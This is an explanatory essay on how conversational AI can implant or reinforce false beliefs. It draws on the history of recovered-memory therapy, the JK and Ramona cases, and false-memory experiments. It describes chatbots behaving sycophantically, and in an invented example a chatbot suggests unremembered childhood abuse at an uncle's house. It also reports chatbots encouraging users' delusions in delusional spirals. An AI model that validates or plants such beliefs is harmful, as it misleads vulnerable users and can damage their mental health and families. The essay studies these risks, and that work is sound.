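# How conversational AI can implant or reinforce false beliefs in suggestible users

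## What it means for a conversation to implant a belief

Conversation can lead people to believe in events that never happened, and sometimes to remember them. Psychologists use the term "suggestion" for a statement, question or cue that leads a person to accept or experience something without independent evidence for it. The best-known example is recovered-memory therapy, in which some therapists of the 1980s and 1990s led patients to believe in childhood abuse that had not happened. People now have the same worry about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which some users treat as a friend or a therapist. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chatbot conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm and whose messages contained delusional thinking, which the chatbot had often encouraged. People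 disagree about how far chatbots are responsible in such cases, partly because they use one word for several different outcomes.

### One exchange, five outcomes

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has felt low and on edge for weeks and asks why. The chatbot asks about her childhood. She answers that it was mostly fine, though she never liked staying at her uncle's house. The chatbot replies that the body often holds on to what the mind has put away, and that her unease may come from something that happened to her there. She remembers nothing of the kind, nothing she wrote is evidence for it, and in this example nothing did happen.

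She might type "maybe you're right" without meaning it, which would be compliance. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, a study of children aged 10 to 15, defines compliance as a tendency to go along with propositions or requests for some immediate gain, mainly to avoid conflict or please others. People may want to please even a program. When *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) asked regular users how human-like their chats felt, only 12% answered "not at all". The woman's chat log would look the same whether or not she believed what she typed, but compliance is different from belief. In *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate*, people's compliance scores correlated with how far they gave way to misleading questions on the spot, but not significantly with the effect of the misinformation after a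 delay.

Or she might come to believe it is true. A false belief is a conviction that something false is true, with or without any memory of it. People commonly believe things about their own past that they don't remember. They are sure that they were born and had a first birthday, for example, because others told them or because they inferred it. The woman could form her belief the same way, from a source she trusts and an explanation that seems to fit how she feels.

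Scoboria, Mazzoni, Kirsch and Relyea proposed a nested model of plausibility, belief and memory, which *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* describes. In this model, people who remember an event also believe it occurred, and people who believe it occurred also find it plausible. But someone can find an event plausible without believing it occurred, or believe it occurred without remembering it. Participants' ratings of ten possible childhood events supported the model. Belief also seems easier to change than memory. According to *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, when other people contradict someone's memory of an event, the person stops believing in it more readily than they stop remembering it. It is natural to infer that adding a belief is also easier than adding a memory, but those studies took beliefs away rather than adding them.

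Suppose that a week later she pictures a dark hallway and a closed door, and the picture feels like a memory. She now has a false memory, which is an experience of remembering an event or detail that did not occur. *Unringing the bell* explains that most researchers who score such reports also require belief in the event, so that they do not count mere acceptance. But a person can also keep the memory after losing the belief. The psychologist Jean Piaget had a vivid childhood memory of his nanny fighting off a kidnapper, and he still saw the scene after learning as an adult that she had made the story up. Definitions vary a good deal between studies, as *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* notes, and published rates of false memory depend partly on which definition the researchers chose.

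A fourth possibility is that she organises her life around her belief about the uncle. She stops going to family gatherings and returns to the chatbot most nights to talk it through, though if a friend presses her she admits she can't be certain. The German psychiatrist Karl Wernicke coined the term "overvalued idea" for this in 1892. *Overvalued Ideas* (Dork, Dimenstein et al., 2026) defines it as a rigid, emotionally amplified belief that starts in normal thinking, fits the person's values and sense of self, and comes to dominate thought and behaviour. Many American authors instead use the term for the midpoint of a scale from obsessional doubt to delusional certainty. The paper follows the philosopher and psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, who held that an overvalued idea differs in kind from a delusion because an outsider can understand how it grew out of the person's moods and wishes.

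They also propose a loop that sustains such an idea. The idea attaches to something the person cares about or fears, the emotion makes the idea seem more important, the person does something to relieve the distress, and the relief strengthens the conviction. They list seeking reassurance as one such behaviour, and a chatbot supplies reassurance as often as anyone asks. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes a colleague's patient who asks ChatGPT about the same health worry 20 times a day. Each answer is sensible, but Sarma thinks the repetition could still make her anxiety worse because no one is there to notice the pattern.

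If no evidence could change the woman's mind, her belief would be a delusion. The American diagnostic manual, which Moore and colleagues quote, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Kiran and Chaudhury (2009), in *Understanding delusions*, add that the person's culture or religion does not account for the belief, and they distinguish delusions from overvalued ideas, which the person still doubts to some degree. This distinction is hard to apply in a case like hers because the claim is not bizarre and conflicting evidence about a house visit decades ago may not exist. A clinician would have to judge by how she responds to whatever evidence there is.

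Psychosis is a clinical state that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thought. Newspapers use the term "AI psychosis", but Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because the shorter name implies that the chatbot is the cause. Sarma's term, which is not a formal diagnosis, covers psychosis that appears or worsens alongside intense chatbot use. Moore and colleagues write "AI delusions" because a delusion is a symptom that can occur without the other symptoms of psychosis.

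One of these outcomes need not lead to the next. Someone can hold a false belief for life without picturing the event, and a delusion need not involve a memory, as when a man decides that he has overturned physics.

### Implanting, reinforcing and giving reasons

A conversation implants a belief when it introduces one the person did not have. In the invented exchange, the chatbot introduced the idea that something happened at the uncle's house. If the user had opened by writing that she had long wondered about her uncle, the same reply would have reinforced a belief she already had. Reinforcing a belief can be as serious as implanting one, since the move from a passing suspicion to certainty may be what breaks up a family. When the user and the chatbot reinforce each other over an extended conversation and confidence in a false belief keeps rising, the result is a delusional spiral.

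Real conversations tend to mix implanting and reinforcing. The woman supplied her dislike of the house, and the chatbot supplied an event. If she then mentions that the hallway was always dark, and the chatbot treats this as confirmation, both have contributed to the final story. A chat log shows who mentioned something first but not what she privately suspected before she typed, so a claim of implanting needs evidence from outside the conversation, ideally a measure of her beliefs beforehand. Experimenters can collect such a measure, but case reports seldom include one.

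Suggestion also differs from persuasion by reasons. In 1919 the psychologist William McDougall defined suggestion as communication that gets a proposition accepted with conviction "in the absence of logically adequate grounds for its acceptance" (quoted in *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*). Bad sleep or a thyroid problem could explain weeks of low mood about as well as an unhappy childhood could, so the chatbot's reply gave the woman no adequate grounds. If it had instead asked about medication, learned that she started a new drug three weeks ago, and pointed out that the leaflet lists low mood as a side effect, it would have given her a reason she could check, though the explanation might still be wrong.

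A suggestion can be hard to tell from a reason when it is phrased as one ("research shows that people with your symptoms often..."). As a rough test, if the user would keep the belief after learning that the reason was bad, the belief probably didn't depend on that reason. A question can also be a suggestion. For example, "How old were you when it started?" presupposes that it did start. Suggested beliefs can be true, so a suggestive conversation does not by itself prove that the resulting belief is false.

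### How a chatbot produces its replies

Four parts of a chatbot can affect whether it implants a belief, and one is its training. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further on human ratings. Raters pick the better of two replies to the same message, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score well. Developers also use other signals, such as automatic checks on computer code, but no rater or automatic check can establish the facts of a private event, such as what happened at a user's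 uncle's house. On such questions the score mostly reflects how good a reply sounded, which is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate the user regardless of the truth.

The guess about the uncle is also now part of the conversation history, the earlier messages that the chatbot reads before it writes its next reply. Unless something marks it as a guess, later replies can build on it as they would on a fact the woman had supplied. The length of the conversation matters too. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models' answers, for instance to a moral dilemma, changed substantially after ten rounds of discussion, and real conversations often run to tens or hundreds of rounds.

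Many chatbots also have a memory feature that saves notes or retrieves passages from past conversations and adds them to what the model reads in a new one. A guess that the user has childhood trauma can return in a later conversation as a note without the original hedging.

The last part is the persona, a set of written instructions about character and tone that the model reads along with the conversation. Developers write most personas. Companion chatbots (those designed or used as friends or romantic partners) depend heavily on them, as do many therapy chatbots (those designed or used for psychological treatment or support). Users can write personas too. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into a series of new conversations and kept revising it. This is unusual. About three-quarters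 of the regular users whom Enock and Margetts surveyed leave the tone settings alone, so most people talk to the developer's default.

### How many people turn to chatbots for support

Estimates of AI use for companionship alone range from 4% to 33%, partly because the surveys ask different questions and partly because they sample different people. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about emotional support and companionship as separate uses in the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) covers a much looser category, any significant social and emotional interaction. British figures come from Enock and Margetts and from *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom. Two surveys cover young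 people: RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) and a Gallup study reported in Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

| Source | People and date | Use in question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% of adults, 20% of chatbot users |
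| Gottfried and colleagues | Same survey | Ever use chatbots "for companionship" | 4% of adults, 8% of chatbot users |
| Elon University | US adults who use the internet, published September 2026 | Significant emotional or social interactions with AI models | 27% |
| RAND | 1,009 people aged 12–21, US, November 2025 | Advice or help from chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Ofcom | 7,533 UK adults, September–November 2025 | Use AI tools for conversation | 12% of AI users |
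| Enock and Margetts | 2,002 UK adults, December 2025 | Personal and emotional support, at least occasionally | 31% of weekly users |
| Enock and Margetts | Same survey | Ever used an AI companion, such as Replika | 20.2% |
| Gault, on Gallup | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries, published November 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

The Pew figures are probably the most reliable for American adults, and even 4% of American adults is about ten million people. Enock and Margetts's numbers are likely too high for Britain as a whole. They recruited through an online survey panel in which 93% had used a chatbot, but they cite an Ipsos study for the BBC that put the national share at 58%. Age makes a large difference everywhere. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a rate among Americans under 30 that is twice the rate for all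 adults.

RAND's figure was 13.1% a year earlier. Of the young people who took such advice from a chatbot, 92% called it at least somewhat helpful, which the researchers note may reflect the chatbot's flattery more than the quality of its advice. And 63% had told nobody they were doing it, so no parent, friend or doctor could question what the chatbot told them.

### Vulnerable and suggestible

None of these surveys counts people at risk, which can mean people who are vulnerable or people who are suggestible. A vulnerable person faces a greater chance of harm, or worse harm, if a conversation goes wrong. Moore and colleagues use this sense when they describe users with existing mental health conditions and little access to care, who could benefit from support but are also more exposed to harm. Suggestibility is how readily a person responds to suggestion, and it varies between people and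 with the state a person is in.

Suggestibility and vulnerability can occur separately. A healthy student may accept every false detail an experimenter gives her and come to no harm. A man with a history of mania may distrust everyone and reject all suggestions, yet still develop a delusion of his own that a chatbot then helps him elaborate. He is vulnerable without being especially suggestible, so a safeguard that only stops chatbots from planting ideas would do little for him. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability to psychosis or mania, but is not certain. That claim concerns vulnerability and leaves open how many healthy people might pick up an ordinary false belief.

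Suggestibility depends on circumstances as well as traits. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* sets out Gudjonsson and Clark's model of how people respond to leading questions. In this model, people may give a suggestible response when they are uncertain of the answer, trust the questioner, and think they should be able to answer, though they can still resist even when all three conditions hold. The model comes from police interviewing, but the woman writing at one in the morning plausibly meets every condition. She doesn't know why she feels bad, she assumes there is a reason she could find, and she has chosen to ask something she trusts. Two-thirds of Enock and Margetts's respondents said they trusted chatbots at least somewhat on health.

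## How recovered-memory therapy created false beliefs of abuse

Long before chatbots, some psychotherapists made the same guess about real patients that the invented chatbot made about the woman and her uncle. They relied on the theory of repression, which goes back to Sigmund Freud. *The Return of the Repressed* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2019) breaks the theory into three claims: people push traumatic experiences out of conscious reach, the buried experiences cause symptoms, and patients must recover them to get better. A therapist who accepts all three has a reason to look for abuse in a patient who reports none. A recovered memory is a memory of past events, usually abuse, that someone reports after a period in which they say it was inaccessible. It may be true or false.

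### From unexplained distress to a new identity

Patients usually entered therapy for problems other than abuse. *"Memories" of Anomalous and Traumatic Autobiographical Experiences* (Orne, Whitehouse and colleagues, 1996) gives an eating disorder or depression as the typical starting point. Many clinicians of the period interpreted such problems as signs of forgotten abuse. Depression and anxiety are common and have many causes, so this interpretation also fit many people who had never been abused. One woman in *A Perfect Symmetry?* (Ost, Costall and Bull, 2002) said her therapist kept insisting "I had all of the symptoms and I might as well admit it". Some patients also encountered the idea in *The Courage to Heal*, a 1988 self-help book that lists supposed symptoms of repressed abuse.

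The therapist then searched for the memory. Psychiatric Times' *Patients Versus Therapists* lists the usual techniques. In age regression, the therapist might tell a hypnotized patient to go back to childhood and relive it. In guided imagery, the patient pictured scenes with the therapist's help. Therapists also interpreted dreams as traces of abuse, and some interviewed patients under sodium amytal, a barbiturate sedative. All of these techniques can produce images and strong feelings, but none includes a way to check whether an image comes from the past or from what the therapist said. A patient in the study by Ost and colleagues said that her first "memories" were vague images and feelings, which hypnosis made visual and graphic. Another described a fragment that grew until it "took on the characteristics of an actual experience".

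A therapist or a group could settle patients' doubts. Many patients attended groups for survivors of abuse, and one recalled "some pressure to fit in with the group and have an abuse history". *Investigating the Memory Reports of Retractors Regarding Abuse* (Li, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) describes two people who confronted their alleged abusers and took the denials as further evidence. *Third-Party Suits Against Therapists in Recovered-Memory Cases* (Appelbaum, 2001) recounts an Illinois case in which a father denied abusing his daughter, and her psychologist told him that he had repressed the memory too. If a lack of memory is explained as repression, it can never count as evidence against the abuse.

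Finally, the belief could reorganise the patient's life. Half of the 20 people whom Ost and colleagues surveyed said they had been advised to cut off contact with the alleged abuser, who was often a relative, and relatives were the people best placed to dispute the story. Of the 23 people who answered Li and colleagues' questions about the belief's consequences, 14 named benefits, such as that their psychological and health problems now seemed to make sense, but 16 reported depression and other psychological problems.

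The psychologist Joseph de Rivera studied 56 people who had later given up their beliefs, and tried to sort their experiences by what drove them. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2025), a review of 17 articles, summarises his findings. In 23 cases the main factor was complete trust in the therapist's authority. Ten people had mainly been building a story that explained their troubles, and two had mainly taken on the role of survivor and interpreted their symptoms to fit it. The other cases involved a mixture of these factors. The therapist's authority therefore mattered a great deal, but some patients developed much of the false belief themselves once they had a theory to build on.

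### The case of JK

Nearly all accounts of therapy creating false beliefs of abuse come from patients looking back years later, and their memories of therapy may be wrong too. *A Case Study on Drug-Assisted Psychotherapy and Recovering and Retracting Beliefs* (Otgaar, Kloft-Heller and colleagues, 2025) has better evidence because it combines an interview with JK, a 54-year-old British man, with his medical records, which include 15 documents from his psychiatrist dated between 1990 and 1994.

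JK's father died when JK was 12, and he became withdrawn and anxious. A condition that made his face flush added to the anxiety. When he was about 18 or 19, his mother sent him to a psychiatrist, who soon prescribed antidepressants and sedatives such as diazepam. JK says he spoke warmly of his father in the early sessions. Then the psychiatrist began to suggest that JK's problems came from a repressed memory of abuse by his father. JK's task was to recover it. The psychiatrist warned that JK would probably have a breakdown, after which the psychiatrist would "rebuild" his personality.

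JK could not remember any abuse, so the psychiatrist tried narcoanalysis, an interview under sedation, and injected him with amylobarbitone, the drug in sodium amytal. During these sessions JK saw images of wolves. According to JK, the psychiatrist took them to mean that the abuse might have been organised and that other men might have joined in.

The psychiatrist's notes support much of this. He wrote that he planned narcoanalysis "to uncover some traumas". Before one Christmas, he wrote that he would next "be seeking to extract the traumas from his childhood". In another note, he wrote that the trauma might be "more extensive than I imagined". Eventually he recorded that "we have uncovered" a history of emotional, physical and sexual abuse. JK says he never recovered a specific memory of any abuse.

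JK came to believe that he had been abused, but he did not develop a memory of it. Otgaar and colleagues explain this with the nested model of belief and memory. JK had reasons to believe that did not depend on memory, because the psychiatrist, an expert, was sure the abuse had happened, and it offered an explanation for his anxiety. To form a false memory, he would also have needed a scene that he could mistake for the abuse, and the drug produced only images of wolves. The psychiatrist told him what the wolves meant, but this interpretation did not give him an event to remember.

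Amylobarbitone may have made JK easier to persuade. Reviews of the evidence, including trials by the CIA, found that this so-called "truth serum" did not reliably make people tell the truth, and critics have long warned that it may raise suggestibility. JK was also taking benzodiazepines, sedatives that make it harder to form new memories. Nobody can separate the drugs' effect from the psychiatrist's, though by JK's account the suggestions started before the injections. Some clinicians still conduct interviews under benzodiazepines, and Otgaar and colleagues see a related risk in treating trauma with psychedelics.

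JK told his brother, who doubted it because he had often been with JK as a child and could not see how the abuse could have happened. This strained their relationship but did not change JK's mind. JK stopped seeing the psychiatrist only because he ran out of money. Some years later his brother showed him a January 1998 *Guardian* article about psychiatrists who implanted false memories in patients, and JK recognised his own treatment in it. The article may have persuaded him when his brother's doubts had not because it explained how he could have come to believe something false. He was also no longer hearing the psychiatrist's side every week. JK tried to sue, but the psychiatrist had no money. When JK joined the British False Memory Society, he met other former patients of the same psychiatrist.

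All the relevant documents in JK's file were consistent with his story, but they don't cover all of it. They confirm the use of the drug, the search for trauma and the psychiatrist's conviction that he had found it. JK is the only source for how the wolves were interpreted. A medical file also can't show whether his father, who died in the early 1980s, abused him. The case is strong evidence of how a therapist can produce a belief in abuse, but weaker evidence that JK's belief was false.

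### What retractors report

JK is a retractor, someone who reported recovered memories or beliefs of abuse and later concluded that they were false. Otgaar and colleagues reviewed the surveys of retractors. In 1994, Nelson and Simpson questioned 20 retractors, of whom 19 (95%) said they had recovered the memories in therapy and the other had read *The Courage to Heal*. None had remembered any abuse beforehand. In a 1995 survey of 40 retractors by Lief and Fetkewicz, 37 (92.5%) had recovered the memories in therapy, and 33 (82.5%) said the therapist had suggested abuse before they had any memory of it.

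Therapy was the main route to recovered memories in every survey, but a later one by Li and colleagues found a lower share. They recruited 56 retractors through a Facebook group, and 33 (59%) traced their memories to therapy. Among the 24 who gave reasons for the recovery, the most common was flashbacks or mental images, followed by a feeling that something awful had happened. Some also named a book, a film or a suggestion from a friend or relative.

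These percentages describe only retractors, so we cannot use them to estimate what proportion of therapy patients developed a false belief. The surveys left out patients who recovered no memories and those who still believe the memories they recovered. The samples were also small and self-selected. Ost and colleagues found all their respondents through false-memory organisations, whose members have usually concluded that therapists were to blame. People who have wrongly accused a parent also have a strong motive to remember the therapist as coercive.

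Ost and colleagues asked retractors about both changes of mind to test some critics' claim that retractors are simply suggestible people whom a therapist talked into a belief and whose families talked them out of it. Of 19 people who answered, 16 had felt pressure to recover memories, only three had felt pressure to retract them, and five reported pressure not to retract. The first memory took an average of 8.6 weeks of therapy to appear, excluding two extreme cases, while people took about four and a half years to become convinced that their memories were false. The two periods are not strictly comparable, since one ends with a first memory and the other with a settled conviction. Retractors might also exaggerate the pressure from therapists. But people who wanted to look like reluctant victims would probably have claimed to resist for longer than two months, so the timing is somewhat better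 evidence than the reported pressure.

The reasons people gave for retracting resemble JK's. In Li and colleagues' survey, eight of 17 people cited outside evidence, the most common reason, and three of the 17 pointed to a magazine article. Several of Ost and colleagues' respondents came to distrust the memories themselves. One could only recall "remembering it during therapy". Some found their memories too clear or too detailed, while others found theirs vague or cryptic, so patients could not have recognised a false memory at the time by any single quality.

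Giving up the belief did not necessarily remove the memory. Among 23 people who rated both their belief in the abuse and their feeling of remembering it, belief fell sharply after retraction, but the feeling of remembering barely changed. Seven still remembered the abuse more strongly than they believed it had happened, as Piaget did with the invented kidnapping.

### The Ramona case and the professional reaction

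The case that alarmed therapists most began when a student, Holly Ramona, sought treatment for bulimia. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported the opening statement of her father's lawyer, who said that a family counsellor repeatedly told her that childhood sexual abuse caused bulimia. A psychiatrist at an Anaheim hospital then gave her sodium amytal, and the lawyer said the counsellor insisted that this proved her flashbacks were true. Holly accused her father, Gary Ramona, of raping her as a child. He lost his job and his marriage, and he sued the therapists.

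Therapists normally owe a legal duty only to their patients. The trial court made an exception, Appelbaum explains, because the therapists had encouraged Holly to confront her father and had taken part in the meeting. In the court's view, this made him a "direct victim" of any negligence. He asked for $8 million. In May 1994 the jury found for him and awarded him $500,000 according to the Associated Press (1994), or $475,000 according to Appelbaum. The foreman said the jurors did not think the therapists had acted maliciously, "but clearly there was some negligence".

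Holly Ramona never retracted her accusation. She told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the verdict had given her father "ammunition to attempt to destroy me more". Her own lawsuit against him ended with *Ramona v. Superior Court* (1997), in which the California Court of Appeal noted that there was no substantial evidence of abuse apart from her testimony. The court ruled that sodium amytal had made her testimony inadmissible and ordered the suit dismissed, without deciding whether her father had abused her. According to the Associated Press' *Repressed-Memory Suit Dismissed* (1997), the court said she had been uncertain before she took the drug and her therapist assured her that she could not lie under its influence. That assurance was false, and it may have mattered as much as the drug, because it gave her a reason to trust whatever came to mind.

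Other courts disagreed about whether accused parents could sue therapists. The supreme courts of New Hampshire and Wisconsin allowed such suits. Those of Illinois and Maine refused, partly because they feared the suits would deter therapists from treating abused patients. The Maine case involved a physical therapist who was treating a woman for a jaw disorder and believed he had detected signs of sexual abuse. Patients had a clearer right to sue, and some won far more than Gary Ramona did. In August 1997 a Texas jury awarded $5.8 million to a woman who said her psychiatrist had planted memories of sexual abuse and satanic rituals, according to Psychiatric News' *Texas Jury Awards Largest Amount Ever to Patient in Recovered-Memories Case*.

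Professional bodies had begun to respond before most of these verdicts. The American Psychiatric Association issued a statement on memories of sexual abuse in 1993, and psychologists did the same the following year. Drawing on this guidance, Appelbaum advised therapists to avoid treatment that explicitly aims to recover memories and not to assume that recovered memories are accurate without independent confirmation. He thought the riskiest thing a therapist could do was to urge a patient to confront the alleged abuser, break off contact or go to court.

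### The dispute over repression

This evidence does not settle whether people can lose a traumatic memory and later recover it. In their 2019 review, Otgaar and colleagues argue that complete memory loss for trauma is rare. Studies of concentration camp survivors and victims of sexual abuse found that most remember what happened, and people with post-traumatic stress disorder often cannot keep the memories out of their minds. Otgaar and colleagues also object that nobody can test the theory properly, because the only evidence that a person has an inaccessible memory is their report of it, and by then the memory is accessible.

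Critics of repressed memory also object to dissociative amnesia, which the American psychiatric manual defines as an inability to recall autobiographical information, usually traumatic or stressful, that ordinary forgetting cannot explain and that is always potentially reversible. They regard it as repression under a new name and argue that simpler explanations usually fit the published cases. A person may have been too young to form a lasting memory, may have suffered a head injury, or may have remembered all along and told nobody. In one report, two children had no memory of a lightning strike they had supposedly witnessed, but side flashes from the bolt had hit both of them and knocked them unconscious.

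In *Tilting at Windmills*, the psychologist Chris Brewin (2020) thinks attacks on the idea of repression are misdirected. He treats whether people forget and later remember trauma as a separate question from how they do. A place or a smell might cue a memory the person hadn't thought about for years. Someone might have deliberately pushed the memory away, or might have realised only as an adult that what happened to them was abuse. Any of these could produce a true recovered memory without unconscious repression. Brewin holds that professionals had agreed by the 1990s that recovered memories could be true, false or a mixture, and that nothing since has overturned that agreement.

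Attempts to corroborate recovered memories have had mixed results. According to the 2019 review, researchers found outside support more often for abuse that people had always remembered than for abuse they recalled in therapy. Dalenberg, by contrast, worked with 17 patients who had recovered memories in therapy and searched for evidence for and against their memories. The recovered memories proved as accurate as the ones the patients had always had. The sample was too small and self-selected to show how often recovered memories are true in general, but the result is a reason not to dismiss them all. A lack of corroboration is also only weak evidence that a memory is false, since sexual abuse usually happens without witnesses.

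Critics add that scepticism about recovered memories has harmed real victims. A history of the False Memory Syndrome Foundation on the website Mad in America traces the phrase "false memory syndrome" to Peter and Pamela Freyd, whose daughter Jennifer, a psychology professor, had privately accused her father of molesting her, which he denied. Her memories had surfaced in 1990, after a therapist asked whether anyone had ever abused her. Her parents co-founded the organisation in 1992. By then 19 American states had passed laws that let people sue over childhood abuse they remembered only as adults, and many early members were facing suits from their own children. The article argues that the foundation's view of memory was used in court to protect people who had in fact abused children, and that it shamed or silenced people trying to understand their own past. Elizabeth Loftus, who co-wrote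 the 2019 review, helped to found the organisation and had testified for the defence in a well-known recovered-memory trial.

The foundation's motives do not show that its claims about suggestion were wrong. The critics' point about its effects is stronger. If a jury hears that memories recovered after a long gap are typically false, this helps a guilty defendant as much as an innocent one. Brewin makes a similar complaint about court cases in which experts argue over repression as if it were the only explanation for a delayed memory. But he agrees with the sceptics that suggestive techniques are hazardous for patients who remember no abuse. Both sides accept that therapy can create false beliefs, and they disagree about how often it does and how much to trust a recovered memory when nobody knows how it arose.

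### How common the belief and the practice remain

Belief in repression is still widespread. The 2019 review pooled surveys from several countries and found that 58% of respondents believed in it to some degree, though this figure counts a Norwegian sample of 2,000 people twice, once for a question about whether murderers can repress the memory of their crime. Among clinical psychologists, agreement was 61% in the 1990s and 76% from 2010 onwards, but the apparent rise may be due to how the questions were worded. About half of the clinicians who agreed from 2010 onwards come from two surveys that asked only whether a traumatic memory *can* be blocked, which is a weaker claim than that people often repress trauma. Brewin adds that many respondents may take "repressed" to mean deliberately put out of mind. A later survey that asked specifically about unconscious repression still found agreement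 of around 60%.

The review of research on retractors describes a recent survey of 402 Italian cognitive behavioural therapists and trainees, 83% of whom agreed that traumatic memories are often inaccessible because they are painful. A therapist who believes in repression may never mention it to a patient, but half of the therapists who answered a further question said they sometimes discussed unconscious traumatic memories with patients. This does not prove that they suggested such memories, since a therapist might raise the subject to warn against it.

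In a survey of 2,326 Americans, 9% said a therapist had discussed the possibility of repressed abuse with them, and 5% said that in therapy they had recovered memories of abuse they did not have before. Both experiences were more common in the 1990s than later. A French survey found lower rates, 4.4% and 2.5%, and therapists' discussion of repressed abuse was least common in the most recent years, 2015 to 2018. Suggestive therapy has probably become rarer but has not disappeared. Neither survey can show how many of the recovered memories were false.

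The French patients were more likely than their therapists to raise the subject of repressed memories, and they reported recovering memories more often when they had raised it themselves. Brewin concludes that some people convince themselves, without any suggestion from a therapist, that they suffered abuse they cannot remember. He argues that the therapist's mistake in those cases is failing to explain that even a highly emotional image may not correspond to a real event.

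## How experiments plant false memories, and how often they succeed

Unlike former patients' accounts of therapy, experiments can measure how often suggestion produces a false memory. Researchers invent an event, check with a relative that it never happened to the participant, suggest it to the participant, and count how many people come to remember it. Most of the argument has been about how to count false memories. Psychologists' estimates of the share of people with a false memory range from 4% to 35% for the same set of interviews.

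### How an invented event can feel like a memory

When people remember an event, they rebuild it partly from what they stored at the time and partly from inference and expectation. They also have to judge whether what comes to mind is a memory or came from somewhere else, such as imagination or another person's story, which psychologists call source monitoring. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* that an imagined scene often keeps some trace of the mental effort that produced it. A person who misses that trace can mistake the scene for a memory.

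The psychologists Hyman and Kleinknecht proposed three conditions for a wholly false memory (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025, *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*). The person must find the event plausible, construct an image or story of it, and then attribute that image or story to their own past instead of to the suggestion. Later models add that the person must come to believe the event probably happened. JK, the patient who saw only wolves, reached this belief but did not form a memory of the event.

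A misleading question can add a false detail to a person's memory. Suppose a police officer asks a witness what colour the robber's scarf was, when he wore no scarf. The witness pictures a scarf as she tries to recall its colour. A week later, the scarf comes to mind along with the things she did see, and she may report it. This is called the misinformation effect, in which wrong information received after an event changes a person's memory of it. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus demonstrated it in a series of experiments in the 1970s.

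Imagining an event repeatedly makes the image more detailed and familiar, and people normally treat detail and familiarity as signs of a real memory. The resulting rise in confidence that the event happened is called imagination inflation. Repeated interviews can have a similar effect. Hyman and colleagues asked 51 students about invented childhood mishaps, such as spilling a punch bowl over the bride's parents at a wedding. Nobody remembered the invented mishap in the first interview, but students had reported memories of 17.6% of the false events by the second and 25.4% by the third. Hyman's team suspected that the earlier interviews had made the story familiar and that students thought the familiarity came from childhood.

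People judge what comes to mind less strictly when the suggestion comes from someone they trust. If a stranger told them they had once cried in a shop, they would probably dismiss a faint mental picture of it. If the story seems to come from their mother, they have good reason to think the picture is a memory.

### Lost in the mall

In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell combined these techniques to plant a memory of a whole event. For each of 24 participants, a parent or adult sibling supplied three true stories from early childhood and confirmed that the participant had not got lost in a mall at around age five. The researchers then wrote a fourth story in which the participant did get lost, cried, met a helpful elderly woman and rejoined the family. They chose the shop and companions to match each family's habits. Participants wrote down what they remembered of all four stories, then discussed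 them in two interviews over the following weeks.

Six of the 24 participants (25%) ended up with a full or partial false memory of getting lost. Loftus and Pickrell called the result an "existence proof" because such a small study could show that planting a false memory was possible, but not how often it would work.

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the experiment with 123 people in Ireland. They excluded another 63 whose relatives said they might once have got lost in a shopping centre. One participant read about running ahead to the sweets aisle of Dunnes Stores in Charleville and then being unable to find their mother. The interviewers were friendly but pushed for detail, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".

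Coders found a false memory in 15% of participants after the written survey, 19% after the first interview and 35% after the second. In the second interview, one participant described running down some stairs into a clothes shop and meeting an old woman in a navy skirt. "It's weird because, last week I didn't remember any of this", the participant said. The researchers' story always included an elderly woman, but the participant seems to have added the skirt.

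Reports of true events also rose, from 75% to 87%. Some of the increase is probably real recall, since thinking about an event for longer can bring more of it back. But participants had also read descriptions of the true events, so they may have constructed some of those memories in the same way as the false one, even though relatives had confirmed that the events happened.

The false memories were weaker than the true ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, people with a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 on average, against 6.1 for their true memories, and they were less willing to testify to it in court. When the interviewer revealed that one of the four stories was fake, 85% of all participants correctly identified it. At most 19 people guessed wrong, so at least 24 of the 43 with a coded false memory identified it. They may not have doubted it before then, because learning that one story was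 fake gave them a reason to doubt the one they remembered least clearly.

Participants' answers just before that revelation are a better measure of what they thought. When asked whether they remembered getting lost, 14% said yes. Another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened.

### How coders separate a memory from a belief

The 35% figure depends on how the coders classified the transcripts. Murphy and colleagues told them to record a full memory if the participant "substantially remembers the event", even with minor details missing, and a partial memory if the participant reported even a small element of memory. One participant was coded as having a partial memory after vaguely remembering that the elderly lady was nice and that it was a relief to see their mother again. Coders did not count speculation such as "I suppose my mam would have been upset".

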